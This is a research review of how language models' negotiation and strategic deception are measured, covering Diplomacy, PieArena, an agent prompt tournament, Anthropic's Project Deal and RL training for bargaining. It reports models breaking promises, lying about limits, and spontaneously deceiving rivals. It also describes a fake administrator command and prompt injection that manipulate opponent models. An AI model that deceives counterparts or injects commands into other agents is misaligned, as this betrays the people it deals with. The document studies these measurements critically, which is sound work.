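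Training results also hint that much of the skill involved in Diplomacy is general. Duffy (2026), in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, reports that Good Start Labs, the company he runs, trained Qwen3-235B on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy. The model improved by more than 10 percent on other games, such as Hanabi and Wordle, and did better on tests of customer support and industrial maintenance. Duffy credits skills such as keeping track of context and coping with shifting priorities, which are useful for deception but also for routine work such as rebooking flights.

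A rising reward during training may not mean that a model is playing better. In Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL*, the record of one training run from December 2025, the average reward rose from 2.2 to 7.0 over 25 updates. But the reward included a small amount for each message the model sent during the movement phase. The model's average number of supply centres rose only from 3.9 to 4.9, and the run had no separate test of playing strength.

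### Playing with and without talk

Duffy and colleagues also had their top two models play without conversation, which helps separate social skill from tactics. They had noticed that o3, unlike Kimi-K2, stayed on good terms with other powers even when it had a large army, which usually makes a player unpopular.

With conversation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points, a gap chance would easily produce between equally strong models (p = 0.79). Without conversation, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points, which would be unusual by chance (p = 0.021). If o3 had been winning through superior diplomacy, its lead should have shrunk without talk. The researchers suggest that friendships held o3 back by making it reluctant to take territory from friendly powers. If so, better social skill can lower the score, and a tester who used the score to look for social skill would sometimes mistake more skill for less.

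That conclusion goes further than the data. The p-value of 0.79 implies a margin of error of almost five points either way on the lead of 0.65. The two leads differ by about 2.5 points, which could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that talking hurt o3. It does show that o3 was the better tactician. Cicero's wins also came mainly from its moves.

### Broken promises

Critics who expect deception from these models can point to a striking set of figures. Duffy and colleagues took eight games from each of four models and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find France's promises. A second copy of GPT-4o then checked whether France's next orders kept them. The models broke 35 percent of their promises at best (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51 percent at worst (Kimi-K2). The rates depended heavily on the kind of promise:

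| Share of promises broken | Stay neutral | Defend or not attack | Join an attack | Support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret the pattern as an "emergent understanding of strategic cost". They argue that models promise neutrality because that promise is easy to keep, and break the promises that would restrict them most.

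Incompetence would produce much the same pattern. A power can stay neutral without writing any orders, but to support another power's attack it must write a precisely worded order that matches its ally's. The models rarely wrote support orders, and about half of those they wrote achieved nothing. The second judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Under the basic prompts, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 59 percent of the time, so it would have broken many promises of support by doing nothing.

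The researchers also instructed the first judge to treat suggestions beginning "Let's" or "We should" as implicit agreements, even though a player who suggests a joint attack, gets no answer and does something else has not betrayed anyone. When they checked the judging on 50 messages, they compared GPT-4o with itself at different randomness settings. Agreement was moderate (84 percent, or a kappa of 0.5 after allowing for chance), but this shows only that GPT-4o was fairly consistent, since no human checked whether its judgments were right.

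The neutrality column is the most informative, because a model usually has to act to break a promise to stay out. Kimi-K2 broke nearly three times as large a share of these promises as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kimi-K2 also offered more joint attacks, but that doesn't explain the overall gap, because it would still have broken about 48 percent of its promises if it had made the same mix as Gemini. The two models do seem to differ in reliability, yet someone who had only their benchmark scores, 40.6 and 39.5, would have judged them practically identical.

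As with Cicero, even a deliberately broken promise may have been sincere at first. Duffy and colleagues describe a game in which Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened war unless Italy, played by Devstral-Small, pulled back two armies. Italy complied. In spring 1908, more than a year later in game time, France invaded anyway, and Kimi-K2 noted in its diary that its army in Tuscany was well placed to take Rome. The entry explains the attack but doesn't show whether Kimi-K2 had planned it when it made the deal or saw the chance later. The models' private statements of intent could often answer that question, but the second judge saw only promises and orders.

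Kimi-K2 was the victim in another game, where it played Turkey against o3's Russia. It gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire although it could have defended itself, and Russia kept advancing. As Kimi-K2 lost its last centre, it offered Russia intelligence about Italy. The researchers infer from the contrast between the two games that Kimi-K2 assesses its opponents, which would be a form of theory of mind. But the games were hand-picked, and Kimi-K2 played a strong France in one and a cornered Turkey in the other, so its position on the board could explain the difference just as well.

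### Lies, apologies and a fake command

To study persuasion under controlled conditions, Duffy and colleagues froze a game at a moment when every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, then repeatedly replayed the negotiations from that point. This took about one eightieth of the computation of full games. They told the model playing Turkey to improve its relations using an assigned method: reasoning, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy or an appeal to fairness. They tested three models as Turkey, with 20 replays per method, and Mistral-Small played the other powers.

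Lies and apologies worked much better than reasons or appeals, whose effects were too small to tell apart from zero, but lies still succeeded only 11 percent of the time. An attempt counted as a success if a power moved Turkey at least one step up from "enemy" on its private scale, even if it didn't change its orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the best persuaders, while GPT-4.1-mini had almost no success with any of the five methods.

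In a sixth method, the researchers gave Turkey a sentence made to look like an administrator's command, which ordered the recipient to obey. It worked 31 percent of the time. Even GPT-4.1-mini could use it, since pasting in a fake command doesn't require understanding another mind. The method exploits a flaw in how Mistral-Small handles instructions and presumably wouldn't have worked on a human player.

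These experiments support the claim that general-purpose models can deceive one another without special training, at least when the target is a small, gullible model. The researchers told the models to lie, so the experiments measure only capability and not how often the models would choose to lie. Sincere apologies also worked about as well as lies, so a score based on persuasion would not isolate skill at deception.

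### What a better prompt is worth

The biggest change in playing strength came from rewriting the instructions. Weak models tended to hold, leaving their units in place, which gains no territory in Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt three times, pushing models harder to attack each time. The first version told models to support their own attacks first. The second called nearly every hold a wasted turn. The third said players who held had a "0% WIN RATE", told models their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards", and added more examples of correct support orders.

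Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 59 to 24 percent. Devstral-Small, playing France, won 9 of 10 games, up from 3 of 10, and nearly doubled its supply centres. Ten games is a small sample, but a jump that large would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time. Larger models also responded. The media company Every reports that an aggressive prompt turned OpenAI's GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender".

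The prompt got Devstral-Small to move its armies, but did not make it any better at understanding or deceiving people. If two testers had used different prompts and judged the model's danger by its win rate, they would have reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

A defender of the score could fairly reply that prompting affects every capability test, and that careful evaluators always try to draw out a model's best performance before judging it. This is a reason to report scores under the strongest available prompt, but it helps less with measuring propensities. The standard instructions already told each model to seek "world domination" and expand aggressively, so an aggressive player was doing as told. Every describes most models as "drunk with power" because they rated more of the other players as enemies as their own armies grew. But a power that must take its neighbours'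 territory to win has good reason to class them as enemies. Claude Opus 4 was the exception, and its ratings softened as it got stronger. That looks more like a difference in character, because the instructions encouraged aggression.

### Which tactics go with winning among people

Human games should show whether winning at Diplomacy depends mainly on deceit. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a large-scale answer, although it does not count lies. The researchers used a language model to label messages from about 4,000 games between people on the webDiplomacy site for eight tactics, including discussing moves, reasoning, building rapport, apologising and sharing information about third parties.

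All eight tactics had a weak positive correlation with gaining supply centres over the year. Discussing moves had the strongest, at 0.24, followed by rapport at 0.20, and sharing personal thoughts had the weakest, at 0.13. No single tactic accounts for more than about 6 percent of the variation in gains (the square of 0.24). When the researchers used programs to predict from the tactics together whether a player would gain, the predictions were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

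Cause and effect are also hard to separate here. Players who write more use more of every tactic, and a player with a growing empire has more to write about. Li and colleagues found that eventual winners used more tactics than losers even when both held the same number of centres, which addresses part of this problem. But cause and effect are still unclear for apologies, for example, which had a correlation of 0.18. Apologising may win people over, as it did in the persuasion experiment, or players may apologise because they have just taken a neighbour's supply centre.

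The eight tactics do not include lying, so true and false offers of support both count as discussing moves. The study shows that ordinary, concrete talk about plans is the best verbal predictor of success, though a weak one.

Li and colleagues then had three small models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write replies at 1,000 points in the human games. All three offered reassurance and shared personal thoughts less often than people do. The model furthest from human style had been trained heavily on mathematical and coding problems, and it talked about moves and passed on information at noticeably different rates from people. Further training on 18,420 messages by people who had gained centres brought all three models closer to human habits. Li and colleagues did not have the retrained models play, so nobody knows whether sounding more like a successful human would have won them more games.

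### Newer models

These scores are all out of date. The 2025 benchmark covered models such as o3 and Kimi-K2, which newer systems have since surpassed, and the leading models of late 2026 do not appear to have public Diplomacy results. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, an undated ranking, includes a few later models. It puts Gemini 3 Pro first at 60 percent, o3 second at 58 and Claude Opus 4.5 fourth at 57, but it does not explain how the games were set up. If the figures are sound, several generations of models barely improved on o3's score. Either strategic skill had hardly improved, which is difficult to believe given progress elsewhere, or this test no longer measured the improvement.

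The closest recent evidence comes from a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. He reports that the models spontaneously tried to deceive, signalling intentions they did not mean to follow, and reasoned about what their rivals believed.

In King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, models from the same companies nearly reversed the roles they had played in Every's 2025 exhibition. The Claude models in that exhibition, including Claude Sonnet 4, were known for refusing to betray anyone. In the King's College London study, Claude repeatedly went further than it had said it would once a conflict had intensified. In one passage of reasoning, it noted that its rival probably expected restraint and that a sudden escalation "exploits that miscalculation". GPT-5.2 mostly did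 what it said, and in open-ended scenarios it lost ground because opponents learned to count on its passivity.

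## Bargaining over money against business students and other agents

Business schools teach negotiation with cases in which each side gets private written instructions stating its limits and priorities. Anyone who has both sets can work out how a deal divided the surplus and which claims contradicted the instructions. This makes honesty easier to check than in Diplomacy, where an observer usually has to guess from a player's later moves whether a promise was honest.

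In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave cases of this kind to language models and to students at an American business school. They collected 167 sessions with people and more than 25,000 negotiations between models, and measured lying separately from money. GPT-5, the strongest negotiator overall, lied about as often as the average model.

### The cases and the score

In Twisted Tree, the simplest case, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of a job after a tornado. The homeowner can pay up to $17,000 and the contractor would accept as little as $7,000, so the surplus is $10,000.

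Other cases involve several issues. In Top Talent, a recruiter and a job candidate must settle seven, including salary, location, start date and vacation. If the candidate cares most about the start date and the recruiter about salary, each can give way on the other's priority and both end up better off. A negotiator in such cases can therefore do well by enlarging the surplus as well as by taking a bigger share of it.

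Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models. They dropped those that could not complete a negotiation reliably and those that struck a deal in a case designed to have none, in which the seller of a landmark house insists that it stay residential and the buyer wants to redevelop it. The right decision there is to walk away. The final pool had 13 models. Each played every other model six times in each role, so each model took part in 144 negotiations per case.

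To rank the models, the researchers took the difference *d* between the two sides' shares of the surplus and assumed that on average it equals

*g*(θ₁ − θ₂ + γ*x* + φ).

θ₁ and θ₂ are the skills of the two models, *x* records who spoke first, γ is the advantage of speaking first, φ is the advantage that one role has in that case, and *g* is an S-shaped curve. If homeowners always do better than contractors, φ absorbs the difference and no model gets credit for it. The method allows for role and speaking order, but a high θ could still come from either bluffing or patience.

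### GPT-5 against the students

Students negotiated with each other in only one case, a job offer called SnyderMed. The 23 pairs of students achieved an average of 87.4 percent of the largest possible surplus. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students when they played themselves. Six of the 13 models did significantly worse. The comparison probably overstates the models' skill, because two copies of one model may find it easier to understand each other than two students do.

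GPT-5 also bargained directly with students in Main Street, a case in which students sold it a property with a surplus of $200,000 at stake. GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus in a balanced sample of 68 completed sales. That margin is too large to be chance, but GPT-5 was always the buyer, and no student bought from another student in this case. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having the easier role.

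In Top Talent, students played both roles, which removed that problem. They had just been coached in negotiating several issues at once, and they took 53.8 percent of the surplus. The 95 percent interval runs from 44.5 to 62.9 percent, so either the students or their opponents could have had a real advantage. Students playing the recruiter averaged 33,675 points and those playing the candidate 23,100. With 20 students in each role, that gap could also be due to chance, but a single case can favour one role considerably.

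Zhu and colleagues describe this as MBA-level performance. Of the 81 students in Main Street who named their programme, only 27 were taking an MBA, and most of those who described their experience had negotiated just a few times. GPT-5 therefore matched or beat business students at the end of a negotiation course, but the study doesn't show how it would do against professionals.

### How the choice of score changes the ranking

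The models' order depends heavily on what the score counts. These figures from PieArena are for models without extra planning help:

| | Share of surplus, several issues | Share of surplus, price only | Surplus created with a copy of itself | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 63.1% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.9% | 44.7% | 80.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.1% | 52.1% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
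| GPT-5.2 | 49.8% | 51.0% | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| o4-mini | 36.5% | 51.3% | 78.0% | 90.7% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 42.4% | 36.0% | 81.4% | 78.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 took the largest share of the surplus of any model when there were several issues, but came eleventh of 13 when only price was at stake. OpenAI's o4-mini came last with several issues and was slightly above average on price. If a tester treated 55 percent of the surplus as a warning sign, Claude Opus 4.5 would reach that threshold in negotiations over several issues but fall far short of it in those over price alone.

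The models hardly differ in how often they close deals. Eleven of the 13 closed more than 90 percent of their negotiations, while their overall shares of the surplus ranged from 40 to 58 percent. On a benchmark that counted only agreements, most models would already score near the maximum, and most of the differences in bargaining strength would be missed.

The ranking also doesn't simply follow general ability. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 and made no arithmetic mistakes in the study, yet it took 50.2 percent of the surplus overall, compared with 58.2 percent for GPT-5. This is weak evidence that bargaining scores measure something specific, though it is harder to say what. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that people and language models used different strategies in a trading game but reached similar surpluses.

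On December 5, 2026, Yale publicised a larger comparison that may soon help show which of five leading models comes out ahead in negotiations, and why. The comparison covers 15,000 simulated negotiations among the models. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement named neither the models nor the winner.

### Whether the best negotiators lied most

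To count lies, Zhu and colleagues gave a judge model the full conversation and both sides' private instructions. It flagged invented facts or rules and false statements about the speaker's own limits. It ignored opinions and vague remarks such as "budget is tight". The lie rate is the number of flagged lies per message. To measure reputation, a second judge rated from 0 to 100 how good each negotiator would be to do business with again.

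| | Share of surplus | Lies per 100 messages | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 23 | 64.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.3% | 18 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.7% | 40 | 63.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% | 27 | 63.2 |
| Grok 4 | 52.1% | 11 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.2% | 34 | 64.4 |
| Grok 3 | 49.7% | 16 | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.6% | 32 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.9% | 19 | 59.5 |
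| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 33 | 62.6 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 44.9% | 6 | 56.4 |
| o4-mini | 41.4% | 20 | 57.5 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 40.3% | 23 | 56.6 |

The best negotiator, GPT-5, and the worst, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, had the same lie rate. Gemini 3 Pro lied most and came third. Grok 4 lied less than a third as often as Gemini 3 Pro, but its share of the money was only 2.6 percentage points smaller. Across the 13 models, the correlation between lie rate and share is about 0.24, so differences in lie rate account for roughly 6 percent of the variation in shares. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7.

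The relationship between lying and earnings also changes with the type of case. Models that lied more tended to do better when negotiating several issues (a correlation of about 0.47) but worse when negotiating price alone (about −0.35). In the price case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told about one lie for every two messages, more than any other model, and finished second from last. Neither correlation is reliable on its own, and a tester could not infer a model's honesty from its earnings in these results.

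Zhu and colleagues do report a statistically clear link between lying and winning. They compared the two sides of 3,270 deals over several issues, controlling for which models were playing. If one side told one more lie per message than the other, its share was 3.2 percentage points higher on average. But one lie per message is a very large gap. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 in these cases was 0.41 lies per message, which corresponds to an advantage of only about 1.3 points.

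Even that small effect may not come from deceiving anyone. The judge counted false statements about one's limits as lies, such as when a homeowner with $17,000 to spend called about $9,500 "truly my max". Human hagglers often make such claims. A negotiator who refuses to budge will make them often too, and may get a better deal because of the refusal rather than because the other side believed the claim.

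Other flagged claims went well beyond ordinary haggling. Gemini 3 Pro, playing a recruiter, told Grok 4 that the company's lawyers prohibited a job rotation the candidate wanted, although its instructions described the rotation as unusual but possible after a legal review. In another negotiation, ERNIE 4.5 claimed that its alternative to a deal was worth $25 million, but its instructions valued it at zero. It seems to have taken the figure from a package under discussion, which looks more like confusion than strategy. Each claim counts as one lie, so GPT-5 and ERNIE 4.5 may have reached the same lie rate for quite different reasons.

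How often the models lied also depended on what they were negotiating. Twelve of the 13 lied more when price was the only issue than when there were several. o4-mini told 6 lies per 100 messages with several issues and 47 on price alone. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, with 48 lies per 100 messages on several issues and 24 on price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a single price leaves more room for invented costs and rival quotes that the other side can't check. A model's lie rate in one case is therefore a poor guide to its general tendency to deceive.

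### Good reputations and bad arithmetic

Models that lied more had better reputations, with a correlation of about 0.69 across the 13 models. This suggests that people may not be able to spot deceptive models by reading what they write. GPT-5.2 had the best reputation and the second-highest lie rate, while Grok 3 Mini had the worst reputation and the lowest lie rate.

The reputation judge was instructed to cap a negotiator's integrity score at 35 out of 100 for clear deception. But it was given only the conversation, not the negotiators' private instructions, so it usually could not tell that a claim was false. A tester who wants to measure deception has to know what the model knew. More capable models probably also write more politely and propose more compromises, which would raise their scores however much they lied.

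Within a given deal, a side whose reputation score was five points higher than its opponent's got about 1.1 percentage points less of the surplus. Across models, those that won a larger share tended to have better reputations, and GPT-5 ranked first in share and second in reputation. Strong models seem able to bargain well and still make a good impression, though within a particular deal, whoever concedes more will naturally look more agreeable.

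Differences in how accurately negotiators worked out a deal's value did not predict who did better in it. GPT-5.2 worked out the value correctly in 100 percent of cases, Grok 3 in 15 percent and GPT-4.1 in 5 percent, yet Grok 3 took almost the same share of the surplus as GPT-5.2.

Most models followed instructions well, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid final contract only 68 and 62 percent of the time, often because they added explanations where the rules allowed only the contract. An evaluator who saw only the compliance figure might suspect these models of ignoring instructions, when the main problem was that they were adding extra text. A few models also sometimes accepted deals worse than walking away, which is more worrying for a client. ERNIE 4.5 did so in 5 percent of cases.

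### Notes on the other side's mind

Zhu and colleagues also ran the models with private planning notes. Before each message, the model had to summarise the offers so far, list what the other side seemed to care about, and mark each item as stated or guessed. It then wrote a plan for its next message. Because the first note must list the other side's priorities, writing it prompts the model to use theory of mind.

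The notes helped weaker models most. When playing copies of themselves in SnyderMed, Grok 3 rose from 85 to 96 percent of the possible surplus and Claude Opus 4.5 from 80 to 90 percent. GPT-5 gained only one point, from 96 to 97. With notes, no model did significantly worse than the students.

Perhaps GPT-5 was already tracking what its partner wanted, while the weaker models could do so but didn't unless told to. But the notes also included advice on opening offers and trade-offs, so they don't isolate the effect of theory of mind. GPT-5 also had little room to improve. Testing the two notes separately would show how much of the gain came from thinking about the other side.

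The notes changed honesty unpredictably. Claude Opus 4.5's lie rate fell from 27 to 19 per 100 messages, while GPT-4.1's rose from 33 to 46. GPT-4.1's share of the surplus fell from 48 to 43 percent, but its opponents also had notes. The test setup can therefore affect how honest a model appears.

### Warmth, dominance and failed deals

Unlike PieArena, which compared models, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts in a tournament that drew 278 people from more than 40 countries. The political scientist Robert Axelrod inspired the design with his tournaments of the 1980s, in which experts submitted strategies for a repeated game of cooperation. MIT Sloan (2026) announced the paper's publication in the journal *PNAS* in June 2026.

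Entrants wrote instructions for a negotiating agent, tested them in a practice environment, and revised them after a preliminary round over the price of a used table. In the final round, agents negotiated over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, and each agent faced every other agent twice in each case. There were 180,098 negotiations across both rounds. The organisers scored the value an agent claimed for itself, the value it created together with the other side, the other side's satisfaction, and how quickly it finished.

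Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. A warm agent was friendly and showed understanding of the other side's needs, a dominant one was firm and pressed its own interests, and an agent could be both. They estimated how each quality related to the results.

Warm agents reached more deals, so across all negotiations they earned more, created more value and left the other side more satisfied. Among negotiations that ended in agreement, however, warm agents earned less than cold ones in the rental and job cases, and warmth had no significant effect on the value created. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they had longer conversations and failed to agree more often.

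The way a score treats failed negotiations can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose a dominant agent closes 70 percent of its negotiations and takes 60 percent of the surplus each time, while a warm agent closes 90 percent and takes 48 percent. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the warm agent averages 43.2 percent and the dominant one 42. If the score covers only completed deals, the dominant agent leads by 60 percent to 48. PieArena's average shares seem to cover only completed deals, since they average almost exactly half across the 13 models, which would be impossible if failed negotiations counted as zero for both sides.

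A warm style does not imply honesty, and the tournament did not measure lying. Warm agents asked more questions, thanked the other side more often and used more positive language, all of which a deceptive agent could also do. The results do suggest that a negotiator can score highly without being ruthless, at least in one-off encounters where both sides lose if they fail to agree.

### Tactics that work on machines

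Some successful entries relied on tactics that would make no sense against a person. One of the best agents at claiming value got opponents to reveal what they were prepared to offer by using prompt injection, which means inserting text that another model mistakes for an instruction. When an opponent later proposed something worse, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that, a technique it borrowed from the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

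This agent came in the bottom 12 percent for the other side's satisfaction, which ruined its overall ranking. If the organisers had scored only the value claimed, a method for hacking another model would have looked like excellent bargaining. The fake administrator's command in the Diplomacy experiments exploited the same kind of weakness.

The agent that earned the most points in the rental and job cases was prompted to prepare by working out its limits, the value of each issue and the other side's likely priorities, then comparing several strategies. It was also instructed to hide this reasoning from the other side. It ranked in the top 1 percent for value created, and its opponents gave it the second-highest satisfaction score in the competition.

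It's normal and prudent to hide one's limit from a buyer, and everyone in these cases was allowed to do it. It's also different from lying, since the agent could keep its plans private without saying anything false. But the example shows that an agent can win while leaving few signs of its strategy in the conversation.

### A real market with unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents bargain over real possessions instead of hypothetical goods and jobs. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee got a $100 budget and an agent with custom instructions. The agents then traded on Slack for a week without consulting the employees. In the market designated as real, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

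Anthropic also ran three parallel copies of the market, for a total of four. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees did not know that the models differed. Because Anthropic assigned models at random, the comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than most benchmark rankings.

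Employees with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. Across the four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are substantial, since the average price was about $20. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku, and a broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

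The ruby sales suggest how the stronger model got better prices. Opus asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down. A higher opening price and more than one bidder are enough to explain the difference. The experiment shows that a more capable model bargains better, but not that it deceives more, because Anthropic does not report how often the agents lied. One agent did falsely claim to have been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person chatting online, as Cicero probably was with its girlfriend story.

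People barely noticed when they had the weaker agent. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When Anthropic asked them to rank the results without saying which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time if people were choosing at random. The sample is too small to show that nobody could tell the difference, but user complaints would clearly be an unreliable way to detect a gap in bargaining power.

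Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic adjusted for this. In *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, agents traded books for Anthropic employees in six offices. The company re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and similarly found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

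That seems to conflict with the MIT tournament, where the prompts made a large difference. The most likely explanation is that the tournament's prompts differed far more. Entrants competed to find the best strategy, and some put detailed planning procedures or attacks on other agents in their prompts, while Anthropic's employees gave a few preferences in a short interview. Safety testers should therefore worry about both how a model bargains by default and what a determined user could prompt it to do.

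*The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 percent more in retail negotiations. It also describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but whose agent negotiated the price down from $1,000 to $900 and bought the phone. A bargaining score would record only the small discount, not that the agent had spent $400 more than its user wanted.

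## What else changes when models are trained to bargain

Released models differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them cannot show whether learning to bargain also makes a model better at inferring what others think or more willing to deceive. Researchers get closer to an answer by training one model to get better deals and checking what else has changed.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks at Facebook to divide a few books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side's private values for the items added up to 10 points. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, which left them too willing to compromise. The researchers then rewarded them for points won in practice against a copy of the imitator. They also had the networks plan before speaking. A network drafted 10 messages, simulated five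 ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the best average result.

Together, training and planning raised the agents' average score against the imitator from 5.4 to 8.3 points, but their average against people barely changed, going from 4.7 to 4.6. People often walked away from the tougher agents, so the share of conversations that ended in a deal fell from 76.5 to 57.2 percent, and the people's own average fell from 5.8 to 4.2, below the agents' average.

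Lewis and colleagues concluded that their agents had "learnt to deceive". They found many cases in which an agent asked for an item worth nothing to it, then gave the item up as if making a concession. In their example, an agent that valued only the two hats first demanded the hats and four books, then gave up the books and collected all 10 points. But they don't report how often this happened or compare it with the imitator's behaviour. An agent that opens by asking for nearly everything will often concede something it never wanted, whether or not it meant to mislead anyone.

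### Rewarding a small model for good deals

SocialRL, a Microsoft project from August 2026, is a much fuller experiment. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, tiny by current standards. They used six tasks. One was Facebook's game, and another was CaSiNo, a similar game in which two campers divide food, water and firewood. In Craigslist and Marketplace, the players haggle over a price. In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter settle five terms of a contract, and in Calendar, an agent schedules a meeting at a time that suits its user.

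The reward depended only on the outcome and ranged from 0 to 1. In Marketplace, it was the buyer's share of the surplus. In Craigslist, the listing price and the buyer's target price replaced the two reservation prices.

The tasks with several issues are harder to score, because some pairs of preferences leave more room for a good deal than others. The researchers therefore worked out a fair and efficient reference deal for each scenario. If *z* is the value the agent obtained, as a fraction of the maximum, and *m* is what the reference deal would have given it, the reward was

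*r* = [σ((*z* − *m*)/0.2) − σ(−*m*/0.2)] / [σ((1 − *m*)/0.2) − σ(−*m*/0.2)],

where σ is again an S-shaped curve. The reward rises fastest around the reference deal. With *m* at 0.6, improving a deal from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the reward from 0.40 to 0.69, while going from nothing to 0.2 earns only 0.09. Nothing in these rewards concerns honesty or an understanding of the other side, so any change in those is a side effect.

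Training a separate specialist for each task raised the average score from 0.389 to 0.619. That is level with GPT-5.1, at 0.619, though below GPT-5.5, at 0.708. (On the two price tasks, the model first imitated example negotiations, because rewards alone did not get it started.)

Much of the improvement on price came from opening below the target price, which a buyer can do without any insight into the seller. The untrained Craigslist buyer usually opened at its target and then raised its offer. Only 3 percent of its opening offers were below the target, compared with 78 percent after training. For an item listed at $275, with a target of $209, the untrained buyer offered $209 and ended up paying the full $275. The trained buyer offered $150, then $165, rejected $250 and settled at $190.

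A model can evidently become very good at haggling without becoming a better strategist in general. The benefits of training spread mainly between similar tasks. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. But the model trained on Marketplace did worse than the untrained model on the other four tasks, and its Job Interview score fell from 0.479 to 0.371. Job Interview training helped more broadly, with small gains on four other tasks.

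### Teaching theory of mind directly

Hua and colleagues also tested whether theory of mind improves bargaining. They split it into INFER, which is working out the other side's private preferences, and ANTICIPATE, which is predicting how the other side will respond to the agent's planned move. They scored INFER against the other side's true preferences. The untrained model got about 62 percent on INFER and 54 percent on ANTICIPATE.

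Simply telling the model to do both lowered its average score on the experiment's four tasks from 0.454 to 0.353, and its score on Job Interview fell by more than half. The researchers attribute this to the prompt exposing the model's weakness at prediction without fixing it. Such a small model may also have struggled with the extra writing. The planning notes that Zhu and colleagues gave to much larger models usually helped.

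Training worked better. GPT-5.2 wrote example negotiations that spelled out its guess about the other side's preferences, its own move and the reaction it expected. One version of the small model learned to imitate all of this, and another only the moves. Neither received rewards for good deals.

| | Untrained | Prompted to use both skills | Trained on moves | Trained on moves and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
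| Deal or No Deal | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| CaSiNo | 0.454 | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Craigslist | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.552 |
| Job Interview | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.353 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

Imitating the moves added 0.046 to the average, and also imitating the reasoning added another 0.046. Because the two versions started from the same model, this is good evidence that the added reasoning caused the second gain. But more than half of that second gain came from Craigslist. The gains of 0.016 and 0.020 in the two item-sharing games are about as large as the variation between repeated tests elsewhere in the study.

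Whether better theory of mind caused the change is less certain. GPT-5.2's reasoning also gave the small model more text to learn from, and probably some general bargaining strategy along with the guesses about the other side. Training a third version on equally long notes about something else, such as the goods, would help separate these effects.

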